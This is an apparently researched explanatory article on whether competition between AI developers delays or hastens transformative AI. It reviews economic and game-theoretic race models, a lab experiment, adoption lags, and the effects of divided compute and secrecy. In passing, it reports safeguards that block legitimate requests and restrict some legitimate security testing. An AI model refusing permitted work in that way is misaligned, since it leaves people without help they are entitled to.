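# Could a competitive race delay transformative AI, and how do adoption lags change the outcome?

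## What is transformative AI, and what does it mean to race for it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect on that scale. Several companies in the United States and China are each trying to be the first to build one that could, and both governments have come to see the outcome as a matter of national power.

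Whether a race speeds up or delays transformative AI is an open question. Competitors spend more and hurry more, but they also keep secrets, repeat each other's work and cause accidents that lead governments to respond. A related question is how long the first company to develop the technology has before the next one follows, and whether it can use that time to make its system safe.

### Where the term comes from

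Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term began at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and wanted to judge how many people the technology could affect and how deeply. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

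Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, and he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
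- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

He said that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he did not claim that either strictly implies the other.

Most related terms describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Transformative AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, distinguishes these terms, which refer to capabilities, from transformative AI, which refers to effects on the economy, state power and international security. Karnofsky wanted the looser term because a system could have enormous effects while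 lacking many human abilities. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, and still be poor at most other things.

AI can also reach a high level of capability before it transforms society. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That is a claim about capability, and test scores can't settle whether wages, output or military power will then shift on the scale of an industrial revolution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, makes both kinds of claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends hold for another year or two, and he likens AI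 to nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution in how far it will reshape policy. The capability he expects could arrive well before the policy changes.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says the comparison with the first industrial revolution requires a larger change than most readers assume. He found that it reminds people of the “fourth industrial revolution” discussed at business conferences, which typically means something much smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far bigger than anything associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. An AI that mattered only as much as the second or third industrial revolution would therefore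 not qualify as transformative.

The threshold is still vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. The objection is fair, and it seriously weakens any forecast of a specific year. It matters less when comparing a world with a race to one without, because the same vague threshold applies to both.

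### Who is racing, and what they hope to gain

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, led the race in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in late October with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a new flagship from each company the following month: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65.

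Google leads by another measure, votes on the website Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them and choose the better one. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the votes, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in the general ranking for the last full week of November and Fable 5.2 eighth. But Fable 5.2 came first in building web pages and in agent tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself. Meta, a fourth American contender, was close behind Google in the general ranking. As ITHome warns, these votes reflect users' taste more than the models' ability, but the differing results show that a company can be ahead at one thing and behind at another.

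The main Chinese competitors include Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. In the same Arena week, their highest-placed models were Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, ninth in web development, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, twenty-second in the general ranking. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but Alibaba has not released the parameters of Qwen4-Max.

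Companies want to be first partly because a developer with an ability that nobody else sells can charge for it. Investors have also staked enormous sums on the result, and roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A small lead might also grow, because the first company to automate AI research could use its AI to develop the next one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of the world's leading AI companies, says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta, add that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

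Anthropic also offers a moral reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that declined to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits, which he says include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, or would leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Anthropic hopes instead to start a “race to the top”, in which AI companies compete on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, doubts this plan. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He adds that a company can set an example on safety from second place. Amodei may well be sincere, but any company in a profitable race would want his reasons to be true.

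The two governments compete mostly through their companies. American policymakers fear that a slowdown on their side alone would cede the frontier to China, Axios reports, and since the spring of 2026 the Trump administration has also acted as a gatekeeper for the industry. Amodei shares the fear. He wrote in November that “we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first” (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In its 2017 national AI plan, China's State Council aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That plan predates today's language models and concerns industrial strength in general, so it is weak evidence that Beijing is racing for transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. Even if Beijing is not, fear in Washington that it is can still drive the race.

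### Leads, lags and the cost of safety

A developer's lead is the number of months by which it reaches a given capability before its nearest rival. For the rival, the same interval is a catch-up lag, the time from a capability's first appearance at one developer until another matches it. Safety techniques spread separately from capabilities. Their adoption lag is the time from a technique's first working use at one developer to its working use at a rival. Their mandate lag is the time from that first use to an enforceable duty to use the technique. Customers' uptake lag is the time from a capability's release to its wide use by businesses, public bodies or armed forces.

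Suppose Company A, whose rivals are Companies B and C, trains a model that can carry out a month of laboratory research unaided, which no model could do before. Its engineers then build a checker, a second model that reviews each step the first one plans and blocks anything dangerous until a person approves it.

| Month | Event | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's model first does the research | |
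| 2 | A's checker first works | |
| 3 | A releases the model | |
| 5 | B matches the capability | A's lead, and B's catch-up lag: 5 months |
| 9 | B runs the checker | B's adoption lag: 7 months |
| 12 | C matches the capability | C's catch-up lag: 12 months |
| 26 | A law requires the checker, and C installs it | Mandate lag, and C's adoption lag: 24 months |
| 39 | Most laboratories use such models | Uptake lag: 36 months |

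B has the capability from month 5 and the checker from month 9, so it runs powerful research models unchecked for four months. C has the capability from month 12 and the checker from month 26, so it runs them unchecked for fourteen months. C is more dangerous than B, even though it took much longer to copy the capability, because it took even longer to copy the checker. A long catch-up lag therefore doesn't protect the world if the adoption lag is longer.

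C has a reason to be reluctant. Suppose the checker makes every task take a tenth longer. That extra time is the checker's safety cost, meaning the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up by using a safety technique. Writers on AI safety also call it the safety tax or alignment tax. Real developers incur it in different ways. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI says that the safeguards it launched with GPT-6.2 restrict some legitimate security testing. Customers who need that testing may go elsewhere. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security.

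A technique's drawbacks can also shrink as engineers improve it. Anthropic claims Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests than the version before it. If that figure holds up outside the company, users now give up less for the protection than they did two months earlier.

### Later invention, later release, later effect

Delaying AI can mean that developers build a capability later, that they release it later, or that it changes the economy or the balance of military power later. These dates can be far apart, and something that changes one may not change the others.

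A company can develop a model without releasing it. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model called Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company had not released the model, so almost nobody could use it. A model may also have no single release date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In its November slowdown, Anthropic put general releases of new frontier models on hold as well as starting training later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement.

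Use then builds up gradually after release. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to the company's frontier models in late November 2026 as in late April, while requests to all its models grew only 1.4 times. Engineers and IT staff turned to the stronger models more often than people in sales or administration. Use tended to grow faster in departments where models had improved more on a benchmark of that kind of work, but the correlation was a modest 0.34, so better scores explain only a small part of the differences in uptake. The data cover one company's customers, and because they count requests, they cannot show whether anyone's output rose.

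A race can therefore bring forward an invention without bringing forward its full effect. Suppose a navy will refit its ships on a fixed schedule from 2030 to 2036, and only refitted ships can carry the computers an AI navigator needs. Without a race, companies would build the navigator in 2033 and sell it in 2034. A race would bring those dates forward to 2030 and 2031. In both cases, the navy couldn't use the navigator across its whole fleet until 2036.

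The example depends on the refits going ahead whether or not the navigator is on sale. If the navy starts its six-year rota only once it can buy the navigator, the fleet is ready in 2037 with a race and in 2040 without one, so the race brings every date forward by three years. The effect of a race therefore depends largely on whether the slow preparations for a technology follow their own timetable or begin only once the technology is on sale.

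Karnofsky's two definitions differ in the same way. Under the rough one, AI becomes transformative when it precipitates the transition. Under the detailed one, AI systems need only be able to do most jobs at the cost of a human worker, even if no employer has used one yet. Muehlhauser takes a middle position in a footnote, where he says the impact need not have arrived by the forecast date if it is more or less locked in by then. If a whole economy behaved like the navy with the fixed rota, a race would bring transformative AI three years closer under the detailed definition but would not change the date of the transition.

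## Do formal models say that competition brings it sooner or later?

Most formal models of a technology race imply that competition brings the technology sooner. They differ on how much sooner, and in a few of them the rivals slow down on their own because they share the risk of a disaster. The oldest models, which come from economists who studied patents, don't include that risk.

### Patent races

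In a patent race, several firms try to invent the same thing, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The timing is uncertain, but a firm that spends more on research improves its chances. If each firm succeeds at a steady rate of h per year, the average wait for the first success among n firms is 1/(nh) years. One firm with a rate of 0.1 would take ten years on average. Adding a second firm with the same rate cuts the average wait to five years, even if neither spends more on research, because only one of them has to succeed.

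Rivals also change how much each firm spends on research. Loury (1979) assumed that firms commit their whole research budget at the start. Each new rival makes the others less likely to win, so every firm spends less, but the invention still tends to arrive earlier because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed instead that firms pay as they go until somebody wins, and found that each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. Suppose two newcomers join the firm with a rate of 0.1 a year. The three need about 5.6 years on average if competition lowers each firm's rate to 0.06, and about 2.8 years if it raises each rate to 0.12.

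Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) also studied the link between the structure of an industry and the speed of its research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that each firm in all three models makes a single investment choice, so it can't react when a rival pulls ahead. In two models from the 1980s, Harris and Vickers let firms watch each other's progress, and a firm that is far behind may give up. Suppose the leader needs two more breakthroughs and the follower needs ten. If the follower starts spending heavily, the leader can speed up and still win, and the follower will have wasted its money. Knowing this, the follower stops, and the leader can then take its time.

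An uneven race can therefore run more slowly than a close one. This is a weak reason to expect delay between the two leading American AI companies, which were nearly level in October 2026. It applies better to companies that might have entered the race and didn't. Competition doesn't always speed up innovation in ordinary industries either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites work from 2005 that found an inverted U, in which more competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it.

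### Trading safety for speed

Patent-race models treat earlier invention as harmless. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the possibility that the winner's AI causes a disaster. Each team in their model has a capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses its own version of the model and defines capability as how quickly a firm could develop transformative AI without safety precautions. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. Each team also has a degree of enmity toward its rivals. At zero enmity, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

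In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, 1.9 and 1.7, and have an enmity of 0.5. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and a team's speed is its capability minus its safety. The winner's safety is also the probability that no disaster happens. Each team values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, its speed is 1.4. The follower can overtake with a safety just under 0.3, for an expected value of nearly 0.3. Letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.5, or 0.25, so the follower overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower must drop below 0.2 to win. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, so the follower no longer gains by cutting safety further. The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

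With no rival, the leader would choose full safety and a speed of 0.9. The race raises its speed to 1.5 and creates a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling its lead would let it double its level of safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, and that teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

In the model, teams receive their capabilities at random and can go faster only by giving up safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) observe in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that it does not account for the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. This limitation matters for timing because a real race might bring in more money, and AI could then arrive sooner without anyone cutting safety.

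Investment plays a larger part in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster. Suppose one firm has 12 units and puts 4 into speed and 8 into safety. If it were split into four firms with 3 units each, competition might lead each to put 2 into speed and 1 into safety. The industry's spending on speed would double to 8 units, and the winning firm would have spent only 1 unit on safety.

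They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while others are racing, the firm may as well try to win. In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. So a government that restricted computing power could delay AGI and still increase the risk.

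### Gan's model of the takeoff period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a race in months. Its model covers the takeoff period, which starts when AI automates the programming side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. The model does not cover how a race would affect when that period starts.

In Gan's model, each frontier developer, or lab, divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent and lets each lab choose its capability share. Running a more capable system is more hazardous, and training a stronger one adds a separate hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slowing down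 gives safety researchers more time before each level, but it also prolongs exposure to the hazard at each level. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out what every lab stands to gain.

The labs also compete for a prize, commercial leadership, which an early arrival makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. When each lab has chosen its best speed given what the others do, the following condition holds:

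V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the cumulative hazard falls when development takes one month longer. A value of 1 per cent means that it falls by 0.01.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
- κ (kappa) measures how far arriving early decides who wins the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
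- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and here has nothing to do with circles. If the prize is Π and each lab also keeps a value B whether it wins or loses, then π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets it at one half for three labs.

The right-hand side is the lowest V at which a lab will accept a month of delay. V is high when labs hurry and falls as they slow down, so they slow only until V falls to that minimum. With three labs, the minimum is 3 × 0.25 per cent plus 7.5 per cent × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25 per cent (8.3 after rounding).

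The same figure follows from considering one lab that is level with two rivals and could arrive a month earlier. Getting its payoff sooner is worth 0.25 per cent. The head start also raises its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 per cent. The prize is worth one and a half times the lab's current expected payoff, so the better chance adds another 2.5 per cent, for a total gain of 2.75 per cent. Speeding up also adds hazard, but the lab's own system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. The lab therefore refuses to speed up only if a third of V exceeds 2.75 per cent, which means V must exceed 8.25 per cent.

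A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. No lab's chance of winning the prize would change, and the rule would account for the whole hazard. The hurdle would then be only the discount rate, 0.25 per cent, so the labs would accept far more delay.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
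|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs could finish with only 0.06 per cent of their computing power because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, and that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. If x is the percentage used for capability research, his formula for the takeoff period in months reduces to 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)). Halving that share from 50 to 25 per cent extends the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1. Cutting it to 0.06 per cent extends the period to 69 months.

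The 18 months for three labs is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ so that this was their best choice. The size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the effect of capability on research speed are also judgments. He describes the result as a scenario and does not claim to have estimated any real lab's behaviour.

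Of these judgments, the full-speed probability of catastrophe affects the result more than the full-speed takeoff period. When Gan varies the full-speed takeoff period from 9 to 36 months, the common rule's takeoff period changes only from 63 months to 84. Lowering the full-speed probability of catastrophe from 75 to 25 per cent reduces the hurdle for three labs to 1.7 per cent, and the common rule then allows 0.72 per cent of computing power for capability research. By the formula above, that gives a takeoff period of about 48 months, so racing saves 30 months instead of 51.

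Below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed racing speed, because labs would go faster than that even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reasonably argues that his figure of 75 per cent should be higher than these because it assumes a takeoff at full speed, but the gap is very large.

The common rule also depends on safety research being productive. If the labs learned nothing from it, an extra month would only add exposure to danger, and the labs would not slow down, either on their own or under the common rule. More productive safety research lowers the risk, but racing labs respond by going faster. When Gan raises the productivity by a quarter, the labs increase their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which cancels part of the safety gain.

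### Why more labs might each go slower

In Gan's baseline, a new lab makes the others race harder for two reasons. Each lab could take the prize from one more rival, and each accounts for a smaller share of the total danger. The second reason depends on Gan's assumption that adding labs leaves the industry's total danger unchanged as long as they all work at the same speed, so each of four labs is less dangerous than each of three. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the labs' incentives, but it is hard to defend as a description of real systems, because a fourth lab training powerful models would probably add danger of its own.

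He therefore also works out a variant in which each lab's hazard stays at its three-lab level. The condition becomes V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. Adding a lab no longer makes each lab take into account a smaller share of its own hazard, so the discounting term stays at 0.75 per cent. Each new lab is still another rival, but the value that labs keep whether they win or lose grows with the number of labs, so the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake.

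With Gan's figures, the hurdle in this variant is 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 again for five. A fourth lab would therefore make each of the others slightly less hurried. Total risk still rises, because more systems could fail.

This doesn't quite show that more competition delays the technology. In Gan's model, each lab's research share determines exactly when it reaches the technology, so luck plays no part. In a patent race, an extra competitor brings the invention forward partly because it adds another chance of an early breakthrough, and that could easily outweigh a small reduction in each lab's effort. Gan's extra labs also bring their own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues divide a fixed amount. Gan is therefore modeling the addition of a new company, while they are modeling the splitting of an existing one, and the only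 result the two models share is that a catastrophe becomes more likely.

### When rivals slow down without an agreement

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

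The analysis compares two patterns of behaviour between two rival firms. In one, both firms always race at full speed. In the other, the leader slows down or pauses when it is close enough to the safety threshold, its rival catches up, and the two then advance together only as fast as safety improves. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour while the other keeps to the pattern.

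The logic is clearest if the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two firms that are level gain extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) by racing instead of pacing. If λ is smaller than this, the danger isn't worth avoiding and neither will hold back. A leader whose rival will race whatever happens gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing to the speed of safety, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader does better by pacing for a while, so constant racing can't be an equilibrium.

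If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3, only racing is an equilibrium; at 1.2, pacing is and racing isn't; at 0.8, both are. Between the cutoffs, the firms would prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to. For hazards that grow with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In one of their examples, where the effective hazard is 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to keep both racing.

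Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher and firms are more patient. It is harder when firms keep their newest models secret. If capability starts far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leader races even when following the pacing strategy. In the model, a race can therefore cause delay without any law or agreement, but only if the danger is serious, the firms recognise it and safety isn't too far behind. No one has measured α, β or the hazard for real AI companies, so we can't tell from the model which region they are in.

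A shared danger doesn't always restrain rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when players choose to deploy AGI. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision. If a rival's AGI would be just as dangerous as your own, the danger is no reason to let the rival go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can keep the whole frontier safe for a time by slowing down. Which model fits better depends largely on whether the leader's restraint would reduce the danger or only change who causes it. The 2025 paper also cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which higher existential risk makes people more impatient. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience would push firms back towards racing.

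### States that choose whether to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, apply similar reasoning to two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one of them then develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which reflects what it gains from adopting the technology later.

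A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the countries can trap each other. Suppose A is 10 and B is 2. Each country has an even chance of being first if both choose the same strategy, and an 80 per cent chance if it alone accelerates. AGI from an accelerated project harms both countries equally.

| | If the harm is 2 | If the harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
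| One accelerates alone | 6.8 for it, 2 for the other | 5.2 for it, 0.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 4 each | 2 each |

With a harm of 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it. With a harm of 4, neither country wants to accelerate if it trusts the other to hold back, but each will if it doesn't. The RAND paper similarly concludes that when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

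The difference matters for diplomacy because the countries in the first case need penalties or some other change to their payoffs, while in the second, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough. *Pacing the Frontier* describes a pressure not to slow down alone, which fits both cases equally well.

The RAND model is of little use for estimating how much a race changes when AGI arrives. It assumes that someone will develop AGI and that a country can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. It therefore excludes the possibility that a country speeds up and causes an accident serious enough to halt both programmes. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the companies involved have their own aims.

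### How people behaved in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and players who were level split the prize.

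A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play was almost equally common in the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

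The design helps explain why, because a high maximum risk is a weak deterrent when a small amount of unsafe behaviour is enough to win. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. With the 90 per cent maximum, the chance of a setback is 90 per cent of one ninth, or 10 per cent. The player therefore gives up a guaranteed half of the prize for a 90 per cent chance of all of it.

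The clearest other pattern the researchers found, in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This supports the models in which each side's speed depends on what it expects the other to do, though the researchers warn that the association may not be causal.

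The paper takes its title from the finding that laggards were more reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out a control for players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, being ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster.

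If laggards do take more risks, they behave differently from the discouraged firms in Harris and Vickers's model, and the rules of the game make that reasonable. Research costs money in a patent race, so a firm with little hope of winning saves money by giving up. Players in the experiment saved nothing by slowing down, and only those who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by choosing Unsafe development. Real developers that are behind have to pay for computing power, and an accident could ruin them even if they never take the lead.

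The experiment also cannot show whether competition made anyone faster, because every participant had a rival. It had no comparison group that developed the same technology alone, with the same rewards and risks. One player's recklessness also did not endanger the other, so the experiment could not test whether a shared danger leads to restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh expect.

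## By what routes could a race slow the technology down?

Most formal models imply that rivalry brings a technology sooner, but they leave out several ways it could cause delays. Rival companies split the available computing power, hide results from one another and have accidents that force them to stop work. Rival governments restrict each other's supply of chips, and some strategists expect them to resort to sabotage.

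An invented example gives a rough size for these effects. Suppose a company that learns nothing from others would need 36 months to build transformative AI. As in Gan's model, its computing power doubles every six months, and four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. If something makes its research S times as fast throughout, the company needs 12 × log₂(1 + 7/S) months.

### Divided computing power

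Suppose three such companies start from the same position. If they pooled their chips, the joint programme would have three times the computing power and would work √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. It would finish in 28 months, so dividing the chips delays completion by eight months. Pooling can't save more than nine and a half months, however long the project is, because each company's own computing power would triple in that time. If computing power didn't grow, pooling would save much more time, since the joint programme would need 21 months instead of 36.

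Real companies do a lot of work in parallel. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while Anthropic and Google trained models of similar ability on their own chips. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV, which adds that five American companies launched or updated at least 10 to 12. Many of these were variants of one underlying model, so the count overstates how often developers repeated a full training run.

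The eight-month figure also depends on the companies learning nothing from one another. If each company instead benefits from a fifth of each rival's progress, it works 1.4 times as fast as it would in isolation and finishes in 31 months, only three months later than the pooled programme. If the fraction rose to about 37 per cent, pooling would save no time.

A pooled programme could even be slower than separate companies. Suppose success depends on a single lucky idea, which a company with a fixed amount of computing power would find in 36 months on average. Three companies searching independently would find it in an average of 12 months. One programme with all their chips would have 1.7 times one company's chance each month, and would need about 21 months. Pooling therefore saves time when progress accumulates steadily, but loses time when progress depends on different people trying different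 things. AI research involves both, but the leading companies use such similar methods that a wrong assumption at one may well be wrong at all of them, so three real companies give fewer than three independent chances.

This disagreement matters to the debate about whether the United States should run a single national AI project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated in *How Big Could an “AI Manhattan Project” Get?* (2025) that such a project could make the largest training runs grow about two years ahead of trend. But that estimate assumes both pooled chips and government spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, so some of the speed-up would come from extra money rather than from pooling. Larger training runs also don't guarantee that breakthroughs would arrive equally early.

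Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought are more doubtful in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might alarm China and so intensify the race between countries. It would also remove the domestic competition that pushes companies to work faster. Their most serious objection is that it would concentrate too much power, which is a good reason to oppose a national project but doesn't imply that it would be slow. A delay of about three months from dividing the chips among projects seems more plausible than eight, and dividing them could even bring the technology sooner.

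### Secrecy

How much rivals learn from each other depends partly on what they publish. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Google has since delayed publishing some of its own research for months.

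In the example, suppose each company benefits from 30 per cent of each rival's progress under openness but only 10 per cent under secrecy. The first company to finish would then need 33 months under secrecy instead of 29. Nobody has measured these percentages, so the four-month delay only illustrates what a large change in openness could do.

Secrecy delays the first arrival only when the leading company's rivals know something that it doesn't. If one company is ahead in everything, its rivals waste time rediscovering its methods, but the leader loses no time because they have nothing to teach it. Suppose instead that Company A has found a cheaper way to train models and Company B has found a better way to give them long-term memory, and each would need six months to rediscover the other's method. If both published, either could start combining the methods immediately, whereas secrecy would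 delay a model that uses both by up to six months.

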